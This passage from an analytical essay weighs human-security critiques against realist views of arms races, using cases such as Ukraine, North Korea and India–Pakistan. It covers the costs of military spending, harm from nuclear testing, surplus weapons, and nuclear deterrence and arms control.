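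Measures like King and Murray's partly answer this criticism, because analysts who use them must state what counts and how much. Another answer is that "national security" is not precise either. Arnold Wolfers called it an "ambiguous symbol" in 1952, and governments have used it to justify policies as different as motorways and tariffs. Keith Krause adds that human security matters because policy-makers have adopted the language, whatever scholars think of it. But wide use does not make a term clear, and Paris's criticism of the broad definition is largely right. He proposed keeping the phrase as a label for a field of research. Analysts of arms races can accept that and still ask how a build-up affects people, provided they first say which harms they are counting.

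Barry Buzan argued in 2004 that human security adds little to the concept of human rights. If the aim of security is to protect the individual, he thought, both concepts lead to much the same agenda. He also saw a danger in the word "security", which governments invoke when they want secrecy and emergency powers. A health ministry may handle a health problem better than the military would.

The Commission on Human Security had proposed that human security helps identify the rights at stake in a particular situation, while human rights help show what to do about them. For torture or censorship, this adds almost nothing, and Buzan's argument is stronger. Human security is more useful for dangers where no one is clearly violating rights, such as an earthquake or a new disease. It also allows clinics and missiles to be compared as ways of keeping people safe, which is useful because a finance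 minister has to choose between them anyway.

### Did it change anything?

In *The Dog That Didn't Bark* (2008), David Chandler argued that governments had readily embraced human security because it required little of them. In his view, it let Western states exaggerate dangers from poor countries without changing their own policies much. Resolution 66/290, adopted four years later, supports his argument, since almost any government could accept it without altering its defence budget.

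Supporters can point to the 1997 landmine treaty, which Canada's foreign ministry promoted in the name of human security. Campaigners might have won it with older humanitarian arguments, so it is hard to say how much the concept contributed. Chandler looks right about arms spending. UNDP wanted military budgets to fall by 3 per cent a year and rich countries to end military aid within three years, but governments did neither.

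### Only states can protect people

Realists mainly object that individuals have nobody but the state to turn to for protection. The United Nations has no army of its own, and its members send troops only when they choose. The genocide in Rwanda began in April 1994, weeks after UNDP's administrator signed the foreword to the report on human security. The Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force there from about 2,500 to 270. The killing stopped when the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army, defeated the government directing it.

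Costa Rica, UNDP's example of safety without arms, also had help from armed allies. It abolished its army in 1948. When exiles invaded from Nicaragua in 1955, the Organization of American States intervened and the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each. Small countries can sometimes do without an army because a larger one is prepared to help, which is sensible for them but cannot work for every country.

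Rwanda supports both sides of this dispute, since it shows that people may need soldiers to save them and that the threat may come from their own state. The realist objection establishes that people's safety requires some organised force. Ogata and Sen's commission agreed that the state is normally the main provider of security, and the human-security argument depends only on the further claim that having a state is not enough.

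Critics on the left have the opposite worry, that strong states will intervene too readily. If people's safety matters more than borders, a powerful country can present an invasion as a rescue, and it will choose which countries to rescue. *Contesting Sovereignty* raises the possibility that human security has become a new justification for war. Lloyd Axworthy, then Canada's foreign minister, defended NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia on human-security grounds. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. The campaign ended with the fall of Muammar Gaddafi, and years of fighting among Libyans followed.

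The UN General Assembly's resolution addressed this worry by excluding the use of force from human security and requiring respect for sovereignty. A government that wants to intervene can ignore the resolution, but it can no longer claim that the agreed meaning of human security supports intervention. The exclusion also disadvantages people whose own government is the threat, because the agreed meaning doesn't support using force to protect them.

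### A secure state with insecure people

North Korea has done well by realist standards. No foreign army has invaded it since the armistice of 1953, and its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. But a famine in the 1990s killed several hundred thousand of its people by cautious estimates, and over two million by others. A UN commission of inquiry reported in 2014 that the government was holding between 80,000 and 120,000 political prisoners in camps, and that it had put military spending first even during the famine.

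Realists can explain why the state armed itself and why it has lasted without calling this a success for the people who live there. But measuring security by the state's survival misses nearly everything that matters about the country, which is why the human-security argument is most convincing here.

Human security is much less helpful in deciding what to do about North Korea. Under resolution 66/290, other countries may help when the government asks, but here the government is the source of the danger. Sanctions may make ordinary people hungrier. An invasion could kill enormous numbers of Koreans on both sides of the border, so by preventing a war, the weapons that protect the regime may also protect some of the people it represses.

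### Ukraine: when arming protects people

In 1994 UNDP wrote that nobody could bring about human security by force, "with armies standing against armies". It expected the threats of the next century to come less from aggression by a few nations than from the actions of millions of people, through migration, pollution and drugs.

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Its forces held parts of the Kyiv, Chernihiv and Sumy regions for about five weeks, and the UN human rights office later documented the killing of 441 civilians there, many by execution. In 2023 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for President Putin's arrest over the deportation of Ukrainian children. The killings in the north ended because the Ukrainian army held Kyiv and the Russians withdrew. Air defences have since shot down many of the missiles and drones aimed at Ukrainian cities.

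The people in those towns needed an army standing against another army, so UNDP's sentence is wrong as a general rule. Its definition of human security still holds, because it lists war by another state as a threat to personal security and repression as a threat to political security. Someone who cares only about individuals can support arming Ukraine for much the same reasons as a realist.

Anyone who values each individual's security has to explain why the state may take away one man's security to protect his neighbours, a question that realists can more easily avoid. In Ukraine, for example, the government barred most men between 18 and 60 from leaving the country, and many of the soldiers who died were conscripts. President Zelensky said in February 2025 that more than 46,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died, and outside estimates were higher. One possible answer is to add up the lives saved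 and lost, and another is that people have an equal duty to share the danger, but writers on human security have no agreed rule.

UNDP's emphasis on people's own choices suggests asking Ukrainians whether the fight is worth the losses. In May 2022 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 82 per cent opposed giving up any territory for peace. By December 2024, 51 per cent did. Most people thought the fight was worth the losses at first, and many changed their minds as the losses grew. A survey cannot settle what the country owes to a man it drafted against his will, and pollsters could not safely question people under Russian occupation.

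The war in Ukraine is also not evidence that arming earlier would have prevented it. Ukraine had been strengthening its army since Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and Russia attacked anyway. Mearsheimer blames the West for provoking Russia by drawing Ukraine towards NATO. Others see Putin as greedy in Glaser's sense and think a stronger Ukraine might have deterred him. The case for weapons that protect people during an invasion is much stronger than the case for a build-up meant to prevent one.

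Even during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a human-security analyst would not treat all weapons alike. An interceptor that destroys a missile over Kharkiv protects the people below, apart from the risk of falling debris. A minefield may also save a town by stopping an assault, but it can kill farmers for decades after the soldiers leave.

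## How an arms race harms people when no war follows

Even without a war, an arms race takes money and skilled people away from health and schooling, and it exposes workers and people living nearby to the dangers of making and testing weapons. It also leaves behind stockpiles that may be used in other wars, and it can give a government the means to crush its opponents at home.

### Money and skilled people

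World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5 per cent of the world's output and $352 per person, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). Spending had risen for eleven years in a row. The latest rise was only 2.9 per cent after inflation, mainly because the United States approved no new military aid for Ukraine. Spending outside the United States rose by 9.2 per cent. In Europe it rose by 14 per cent, above the 10 per cent that Wallace associated with arms races.

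Algeria and Morocco are a better example of rivals at peace than Europe, because some European military spending pays for a war already under way. The two countries have not fought a full war since 1963. A quarter of Algeria's government spending goes to its armed forces, against a world average of 6.9 per cent. SIPRI attributes much of both countries' military spending to their quarrel over Western Sahara.

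The UN Secretary-General's report *The Security We Need* (2025) compares military spending with what poorer countries lack. Low- and lower-middle-income countries are $97 billion a year short of what they need to meet their education targets. Basic health care for everyone in low- and middle-income countries would cost $100 billion to $400 billion a year. Military spending grew by $229 billion in 2024, more than enough to close the education gap and meet the lowest health estimate for a year.

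This shows how large the sums are, but a German government that bought fewer tanks would not necessarily pay for schools in Chad. The connection is more direct in Britain, where the government announced in February 2025 that it would cut foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income to pay for defence. A build-up in Europe therefore also harms some people on other continents.

The UN reports that in low- and middle-income countries, a 1 per cent rise in military spending is associated with a fall of about 0.96 per cent in public spending on health. In upper-middle-income countries, the fall is about 0.56 per cent. The UN also finds that governments that spend a larger share of their budgets on the military spend a smaller share on social programmes. This is partly arithmetic, because budget shares must add up to 100 per cent.

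Balima, Bebee and colleagues (2026), writing for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reached a less gloomy conclusion after examining 215 large military build-ups in 164 countries since 1946. On average, the build-ups did not reduce social spending. Governments borrowed about two-thirds of the money, and within three years public debt had risen by about 7 percentage points of GDP. Social spending fell substantially when governments paid mainly by cutting other programmes, as they did in about a quarter of cases. It also fell in wartime, regardless of how governments paid.

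Differences in access to credit can reconcile the two sets of findings. A government that can borrow can buy missiles and keep its clinics open, at least until the interest is due. Poor countries are more often unable to borrow, so they more often have to cut something immediately.

Borrowing cannot replace skilled people, though. An engineer working on missile guidance is not available to work on water pumps. Balima and colleagues found that the number of military personnel rises by about 13 per cent within three years of the start of a build-up. Tian and Liang (2025), in *Rebalancing Military Spending Towards Achieving Sustainable Development*, argue that this takes labour from manufacturing, health and education. The loss is smaller where recruits would otherwise have been unemployed, and armies also train mechanics and medics who later take civilian jobs.

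Critics of arms spending also often argue that it creates fewer jobs than other public spending. The UN cites American figures in which $1 billion creates 11,200 jobs in the military, 17,200 in health care and 26,700 in education. These differences mainly reflect the cost of each job, about $89,000 in the military and $37,000 in education. The figures are a good reason to prefer schools if the aim is to employ people, but they don't show whether a country needs more soldiers or more teachers.

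### Does military spending slow growth?

If arms spending made economies grow more slowly, people would lose far more than the military budget itself. Economists have studied this for fifty years and still disagree about whether military spending speeds up or slows growth. Alptekin and Levine, in *Military Expenditure and Economic Growth*, combined 169 estimates from 32 studies and found a very small positive effect. Yeşilyurt and Yeşilyurt (2019), in *Meta-analysis, military expenditures and growth*, found an average effect close to zero in a much larger sample. Simpartl (2024), in *Military Expenditure and Economic Growth*, combined 405 estimates from 67 studies and found a negative effect.

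The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because all three averages are small. After allowing for other influences, Simpartl's estimates of the correlation between military spending and growth are between about −0.05 and −0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring them shows that military spending accounts for at most about 1 per cent of the differences in growth that the other influences don't explain.

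The choice of studies explains part of the disagreement. Simpartl added newer studies, which give more negative results, to those Alptekin and Levine had used. Data from the 1990s also lower the estimates. Many governments cut their forces after the Cold War, and Simpartl takes the result as a sign that de-escalation is beneficial, though much else changed in that decade.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Military spending can look good for growth because growing economies collect more tax and can afford larger armies, or bad for growth because wars raise military spending and damage economies. The results also depend on the period measured. Balima and colleagues find that hiring soldiers boosts the economy more in the short term than buying equipment does, while Tian and Liang cite research on NATO countries in which spending a larger share of the military budget on personnel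 goes with slower growth. Both could be right, since soldiers spend their wages immediately but add little to what a country can produce later.

To reduce these problems, Balima and colleagues looked at peacetime build-ups that recent growth and revenue did not predict, and left out fragile states and exporters of raw materials. In this sample, an extra dollar of military spending added about one dollar to output. That dollar of output was the weapon or the soldier's work, so the rest of the economy stayed about the same size, while government debt rose. Tian and Liang cite estimates that, in the European Union, a dollar spent on health, education or social protection adds between two and four dollars to output.

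Those estimates may be generous, but the comparison correctly identifies the main loss as the things people go without because the money went to the military. Nobody has a reliable worldwide figure for how many die as a result. Military spending probably does not make most countries much poorer.

The American nuclear programme gives an idea of how much an arms race can cost. *Atomic Audit* (1998), a study for the Brookings Institution by Stephen Schwartz and his co-authors, found that the United States spent at least $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 dollars. That is more than $11 trillion at today's prices, and was 29 per cent of all American military spending in the period. Only about 7 per cent of the money went on the bombs themselves, and more than half went on the aircraft, missiles and submarines to deliver them. Dealing with the waste and contamination,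 including work still to come, added hundreds of billions of dollars, while compensation for people the programme had harmed came to about $2 billion.

### Making and testing the weapons

Many of those people were miners. The United States bought uranium from mines on Navajo land in the south-west, where poor ventilation let radioactive radon gas build up underground. A study published in 1995 found that Navajo miners had died of lung cancer at 3.3 times the expected rate. In the Soviet Union, the Mayak plutonium plant poured radioactive waste into the Techa river from 1949 to 1956, while villagers downstream drank the water. Researchers who followed nearly 30,000 of them attributed 63 per cent of their deaths from leukaemia to the radiation, but only 2.5 per cent of their much more numerous deaths from other cancers. (Biological weapons had accidents of their own, including a deadly leak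 of Soviet anthrax in 1979.)

Testing exposed far more people to radiation. Between 1945 and 1980 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China carried out more than 500 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Tests in 1961 and 1962 accounted for over half of the total explosive power, after the Soviet Union ended a three-year pause in testing and the United States followed. So a large part of the fallout came from each side responding to the other.

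Scientists usually estimate the deaths by adding up everyone's dose to get a total in person-sieverts, then multiplying it by the risk of fatal cancer per unit of dose. A UN scientific committee estimated that the tests will eventually deliver about 30 million person-sieverts. At five deaths per 100 person-sieverts, a common assumption, the tests would eventually kill 1.5 million people. At eight per 100, they would kill 2.4 million, the figure International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War published in 1991. The group expected about 430,000 of these deaths by 2000. A 2026 report for Norwegian People's Aid put the eventual toll at four million or more by including heart attacks and strokes.

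Most of the dose behind the larger totals comes from carbon-14, which will deliver tiny amounts of radiation to billions of people over thousands of years. The calculation assumes that even the smallest dose carries a proportionate risk. Radiation-protection agencies make the same assumption, but nobody can check it at such low doses or identify the individuals who die. The estimate of 430,000 deaths by 2000 is therefore easier to defend than the estimates in the millions, though they all rest on the same method.

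Estimates for the United States differ even more. Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land reported in 2006 that external radiation from fallout would eventually cause about 22,000 cancers among Americans, half of them fatal. They also expected about 49,000 thyroid cancers, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000. Few of these would be fatal. Most of the patients had been children in the 1950s, when they drank milk containing radioactive iodine from cows that grazed on contaminated grass.

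The economist Keith Meyers instead compared death rates in American counties that had received more and less fallout, and estimated that nuclear testing caused between 340,000 and 690,000 deaths from 1951 to 1973. His method can pick up harms that the dose calculations miss, but other differences between the counties may explain some of the deaths. His totals imply a risk per unit of dose many times higher than researchers have found among survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the lower estimates from dose calculations look more credible.

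Some people also received much heavier doses than the average. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton bomb at Bikini in the Marshall Islands, more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected. Ash fell on the people of Rongelap, and the Americans took about two days to evacuate them. Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated in 2010 that fallout would account for 1.6 per cent of cancers among some 25,000 Marshall Islanders, but 55 per cent among the 82 people who had been on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae.

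Governments generally tested nuclear weapons far from their capitals, among people who had little say. The Soviet Union used the Kazakh steppe, Britain used Aboriginal land in Australia, and France used the Algerian Sahara and then Polynesia. Testing states could reasonably say that the bombs protected their own citizens. That argument did not apply to the people of the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested. They lived under American administration but were not American citizens, and no foreign power had been threatening them.

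Ordinary ammunition also endangers people who live near it. In January 2002 an army depot in Lagos caught fire and exploded, killing more than 1,000 people, many of whom drowned in a canal as they fled.

### Old weapons in new wars

Rifles and rockets can work for fifty years, longer than most of the rivalries that lead governments to buy them. Albania's communist rulers filled depots around the country with weapons and ammunition to fight off an invasion that never came. In 1997, after fraudulent investment schemes collapsed, crowds looted more than half a million guns. About 2,000 people died in the disorder, and smugglers took many of the weapons to Kosovo, where rebels were preparing to fight Serbia. In 2008, an explosion at Gërdec, where workers were dismantling the old shells, killed another 26 people.

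The end of the Cold War produced surpluses on a much larger scale. In March 1999, 68 tonnes of weapons arrived in Burkina Faso from Ukraine, which had inherited vast Soviet stocks. A UN panel found that the weapons had gone on to Liberia, and that some were for the rebels in Sierra Leone. Weapons from Muammar Gaddafi's arsenal also spread abroad after he fell from power in Libya in 2011. Fighters returning to Mali from his army brought weapons with them, and a rebellion began there within months. The UN holds that arms from Libya strengthened insurgents across the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara.

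The number of deaths attributable to the surpluses is harder to estimate. The UN reports that the uncontrolled spread of small arms contributed to about 700,000 deaths in conflicts between 2015 and 2021, but many of the killers would have found other weapons, and many of the guns were never part of an arms race. Oliver Pamp and colleagues (2018) concluded that arms imports did not cause civil wars by themselves but made them significantly more likely in countries where conditions already favoured civil war. Albania, Mali and Sierra Leone all fit that description.

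### Arsenals turned on people at home

An army large enough to deter a neighbour can usually defeat unarmed protesters. Syria built up its tanks, aircraft and artillery to fight Israel, and acquired chemical weapons largely to offset Israel's nuclear ones. It never used the chemical weapons against Israel. In August 2013, two years into an uprising, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit opposition-held suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people. The American government blamed the Syrian army and put the death toll at 1,429.

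Shannon Blanton found in 1999 that developing countries that imported more arms tended to have worse records of torture, killing and political imprisonment. Repressive governments have more reason to buy arms, so repression may partly explain the imports. A government also needs very little equipment to terrorise people. Many of the killers in Rwanda used machetes, and a secret police force can work with informers and pistols, or now with AI surveillance. An arms race mostly adds heavy weapons, which let a government bombard a rebellious city from a distance, as Syria's government did for years.

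### The cost of being unarmed

A realist can accept every harm described so far and still think the build-ups were right. On this view, clinics are no use to people whose country has been overrun, and a government that disarms to build them will still have armed neighbours. It should therefore compare the cost of its army with what would happen to the same country if it were unarmed, rather than with a world in which nobody needs armies.

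The cost of war strongly supports the argument for spending on deterrence. Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver (2026), in *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices*, report that output falls by about 3 per cent when a major conflict begins on a country's territory and is about 7 per cent lower within five years. By SIPRI's figures, Ukraine spent 3.7 per cent of its GDP on its armed forces in 2016 and 40 per cent in 2025. The difference would have paid for extra military spending of 3 per cent of GDP every year for twelve years. If that spending had deterred Russia, it would have cost much less than the war, even without counting the deaths. The growth studies do not measure this benefit, because wars that were prevented do not appear in their data.

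The argument holds when a rival would otherwise attack, more weapons would prevent or blunt the attack, and no cheaper policy would work as well. South Korea probably meets all three conditions. North Korea invaded it in 1950, starting a war that killed more than two million people, and has not invaded again. South Korea has since become rich and now spends 2.6 per cent of its GDP on defence, although American troops have also helped to protect it. Even the UN, which wants military spending to fall, accepts that some countries have to put scarce money into basic security before they can develop.

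But the same argument does not justify spending that only cancels out a rival's. Suppose the invented countries Arlen and Borra again have 500 missiles each, and an attacker's chance of winning equals its share of all the missiles. Borra would have a 50 per cent chance of winning if it attacked. If only Arlen builds another 500, Borra's chance falls to 33 per cent, which makes Arlen somewhat safer. Borra then builds 500 as well, and its chance returns to 50 per cent.

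The realist comparison cannot justify the two decisions together, because both countries would have been just as safe if they had stayed at 500. It justifies each decision only on its own, since either country would have been worse off standing still while the other built. Anyone defending a matched build-up has to show either that larger forces on both sides make war so destructive that neither dares to start one, or that a country needs a certain minimum to guard a long border whatever its rival has.

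### A 5 per cent cut by India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan fought a short conflict with aircraft, drones and missiles in May 2025. According to SIPRI, India spent $92.1 billion on its armed forces that year and Pakistan spent $11.9 billion. If each cut its spending by 5 per cent, India would still outspend Pakistan by 7.7 to 1, but India would free $4.6 billion a year and Pakistan $0.6 billion. India's savings would equal about two-fifths of its central government's health budget. Pakistan's, if spent on health, would raise public funding for it by about a sixth.

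In 2025 India instead raised its spending by 8.9 per cent and Pakistan by 11 per cent. Pakistan had acknowledged to the UN that rising military spending can draw money away from needs such as health and education. But it would not be safe for Pakistan to cut alone, because the ratio would widen to 8.1 to 1 and India would have no need to give anything in return. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, since each side does better by keeping its forces whatever the other does.

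The amounts at stake explain the caution. Five years into a major war, the typical loss is 7 per cent of GDP. Pakistan's GDP is about $410 billion, so it would lose about $29 billion a year. Even if the government counted only one such year and ignored the deaths, the expected loss from a 5 per cent cut would exceed the $0.6 billion saved if the cut raised the yearly chance of war by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would raise the chance by that much, or at all, but generals tend to assume that it would.

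A joint cut would avoid that risk, but the two governments would have to agree on it and then trust each other's accounts. Pakistan might object that equal percentage cuts would preserve India's lead, much as Britain's 1907 proposal for a naval freeze would have preserved Britain's. India also has reason to refuse, because it arms against China as well as Pakistan, and China spends more than three and a half times as much as India and would not be cutting anything.

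## Nuclear and biological weapons: deterrence weighed against risk to people

India and Pakistan stopped fighting after four days in May 2025. Many realists would say they stopped so soon because both have nuclear weapons. A human-security assessment also has to consider what would have happened if they had kept fighting. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the two countries could kill more than two billion people, most of them by famine, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Other scientists doubt that so much smoke would rise high enough to have this effect.

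### How nuclear deterrence works

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguished defence from deterrence. A strong fort is a form of defence, which discourages attackers because they expect to fail. A nuclear missile cannot keep an enemy out, but it can deter an attack because its owner can punish the attacker. Waltz summed up the message of a purely deterrent force as "Although we are defenceless, if you attack we will punish you".

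The threat of nuclear retaliation works only if the weapons would survive an attack. If an enemy could destroy all of a country's missiles on the ground, that country could not retaliate, and in a crisis it would be tempted to fire first. A *second-strike force* can survive a surprise attack and still retaliate. Governments protect such forces by putting missiles in concrete silos, on trucks that keep moving and, above all, in submarines.

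Nobody has found a way to protect cities from a large nuclear attack. Jervis called this situation "a triumph not of the offense, but of deterrence". He thought secure second-strike forces had much the same effect as a strong advantage for defence, because two enemies can both have them and neither gains by striking first. They are also fairly cheap. In 1978 the United States spent less than 1 per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack, and it could protect its missiles for much less than the Soviet Union would have to spend trying to destroy them.

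Nuclear missiles become obsolete more slowly than battleships did. Battleships had to fight each other, but a missile only has to reach a city, so it stays useful even when a rival builds a newer one. Waltz concluded that, within wide limits, differences in the number of weapons matter little, because a government will try to avoid losing any cities whether it expects to lose two or ten.

### Why missile defences and multiple warheads were dangerous

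Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual meaning of offensive and defensive weapons, because a state that could shield its cities could attack without fearing retaliation. Even an imperfect shield might be enough, since it would have to stop only the few missiles that survived a first strike. This was the reasoning behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It also explains why some supporters of arms control opposed defences for cities but favoured defences for missile silos, which protect a country's ability to retaliate.

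Multiple warheads also threatened the balance, by strengthening offence. In the 1960s the United States developed missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target (MIRVs), partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. It began deploying them in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed. The 1972 treaty on missile defences removed much of the original reason for MIRVs but did not limit them.

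An invented example shows how putting several warheads on each missile can encourage a first strike. Two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys about 80 silos and has no missiles left, while the victim has about 20. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can aim two at every silo by firing only 20 missiles. It destroys about 96 silos and keeps 80 missiles with 800 warheads, while the victim keeps about four missiles with 40 warheads. Those 40 could still destroy many cities, but a government that expected such an attack might fire all 100 of its missiles before it lost them.

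Submarines avoid most of this problem because they are hard to find, so one side's submarine missiles are of little use against the other side's submarines. Jervis thought that if both sides relied on submarines, neither would need to respond however many missiles the other built. A country could show that it was not planning a first strike by doing no research on hunting submarines. But navies also want to hunt submarines to protect their shipping, and better sensors or AI might one day make submarines easier to find.

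Jervis considered two reasons why the size of a nuclear arsenal might still matter. Other countries might take a larger arsenal as a sign of greater resolve, and a state with more missiles might win a slow nuclear war of attrition, fought with a few warheads at a time. He answered that superiority helps in a confrontation only if both sides believe it does, and that the United States could simply say it did not believe this. Fighting a limited nuclear war would also require great confidence that the enemy would keep to the limits.

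### From fifty warheads to 70,300

The United States had about 50 nuclear weapons in 1948 and thousands by the mid-1950s, according to Timothy Hoyt's chapter for Mahnken and colleagues. The world total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, far more than a second-strike force needs. A 1950 American planning document had assumed that 100 bombs on the right targets could cripple American industry.

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, blamed the arms race on an "action-reaction phenomenon" in which each side's build-up triggered the other's. Some evidence supports him. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, led Washington to reconsider its whole strategy, and the launch of Sputnik in 1957 sped up American work on missiles. But when the analyst Andrew Marshall reconstructed Soviet spending in the late 1960s, he found that the two programmes followed each other only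 loosely. A secret history for the Pentagon concluded that a domestic conflict between "dread of communism" and "dread of deficit spending" shaped American forces more than direct interaction with the Soviet Union did.

Nuclear weapons could address both fears. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe against larger Soviet armies, and bombs were cheaper than soldiers. The American air force, navy and army also competed for nuclear missions and the budgets that came with them. By the late 1950s the air force controlled roughly half the defence budget. In the Soviet Union, design bureaus and branches of the armed forces competed in much the same way. As with the German navy before 1914, fear of a rival explains the start of the build-up much better than its eventual size.

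Jervis eventually doubted that fear explained even the underlying conflict. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls an article in which Jervis asked whether the Cold War was a security dilemma. Gavin read it three or four times before he realised that Jervis's answer was no. Jervis accepted that the superpowers often frightened each other unintentionally, but he traced their hostility to a clash between their social systems, as each power wanted to remake the world in its own way. Neither could have made the other feel secure without giving up something it valued more than lower military spending.

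The timing supports him. Most of the reduction in warheads came in the 1990s, after Soviet foreign policy had changed and the Soviet Union had collapsed. The cuts were more a result of the Cold War's end than a cause of it. Even so, a security dilemma can make a real conflict more dangerous, as happened with MIRVs.

The table shows the early 2026 estimates from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025), which they update regularly. The totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

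| Country | Warheads available for use | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). In *World nuclear forces* (2026), Kristensen and Korda put the latest rise at about 130 and estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American.

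### Arms control after New START

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, rejected it. A study reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The same study argues that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

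New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its central limits while the two sides negotiated a replacement, but President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The Russian daily Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") reported that Washington wanted an improved agreement that included China.

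The treaty had also given both sides, and the public, official figures on deployed forces. Without them, each government has to rely more on its own intelligence agencies. In the 1950s, US intelligence estimated the Soviet bomber fleet at several times its real size.

On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards limits. Trump said that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building. He said, "You only need about ten", but added that deep cuts would be hard for him. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates, which may be a small opening for talks.

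Daryl Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association, wants the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to freeze the size of their nuclear forces. A freeze would leave China with 620 warheads and the United States with 3,700, so China has the same reason to object that Germany had to the British naval freeze of 1907. China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Kristensen and Korda think China's first deployments of warheads on missiles are probably meant to strengthen its ability to retaliate. American planners may see the same missiles as part of a combined Russian and Chinese threat.

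Three countries cannot all feel safe if each insists on having as many weapons as the other two combined. If the United States matched Russia and China together, Russia would need more weapons than the United States to match the other two, and the United States would then be behind again. All three can be safe, however, if each wants only a force that could survive an attack and retaliate.

### Waltz, Sagan and the chance of an accident

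Waltz pointed out in 1981 that the major powers had gone 35 years without a general war, whereas only 21 years had separated the two world wars. He credited nuclear weapons and a world with only two superpowers, in which each could more easily tell whom to fear and how strong that rival was.

Waltz thought that countries had gone to war in the past because they could hope to win with bearable losses. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s expecting an easy victory. In 1914 neither Germany nor France tried very hard to avoid war, though both thought their forces were evenly matched. Waltz argued that no government could make the same mistake about a nuclear war, because it would see little reason to fight when it couldn't win much and might lose everything.

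The peace Waltz described has lasted more than eighty years. But there has been only one such period, and people have offered other explanations for it, including the memory of two world wars and the strength of American alliances. One of Waltz's own explanations has weakened because China is becoming a third major nuclear power. Cimbala (2017) warns in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* that a world of several regional nuclear rivalries differs from the Cold War in ways realist theory leaves out.

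Waltz argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would make peace more likely. He expected a nuclear exchange to stay small. According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, he thought a few well-chosen warheads would probably bring rapid de-escalation, and that a nuclear-armed Iraq would be more cautious than one without the bomb.

The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in the book that grew out of this argument, Waltz and Sagan's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He expects new nuclear states to lack adequate controls over their weapons. Stanford FSI's *Arms Control*, a university research page, explains that such pessimism rests on the view that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies, rather than statesmen, control nuclear weapons. Even under a rational president, an arsenal may be unsafe because these organisations may follow routines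 that no longer make sense, hide their mistakes, or prefer plans that suit their own interests.

Sagan also worried that a rival may attack to stop a new arsenal before it is secure. Waltz recognised this temptation too. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

Waltz cited Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as examples of the caution that nuclear weapons produce. Both men were cautious, but neither controlled everything his forces did. Sagan found an example in his research on the American military. On 25 October, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which is thought to have been a bear, and set off an alarm that rang at other bases. The alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin had faulty wiring, so pilots there heard the order to take off in fighters armed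 with nuclear missiles. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

Two days later, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. An officer aboard later said that the captain, who was out of contact with Moscow and thought war might have begun, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. In this account, other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. The presence of the torpedo is undisputed, though other witnesses dispute parts of the story.

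Warning systems can fail too. In November 1979, computers at the American air-defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. Fighters took off before officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack.

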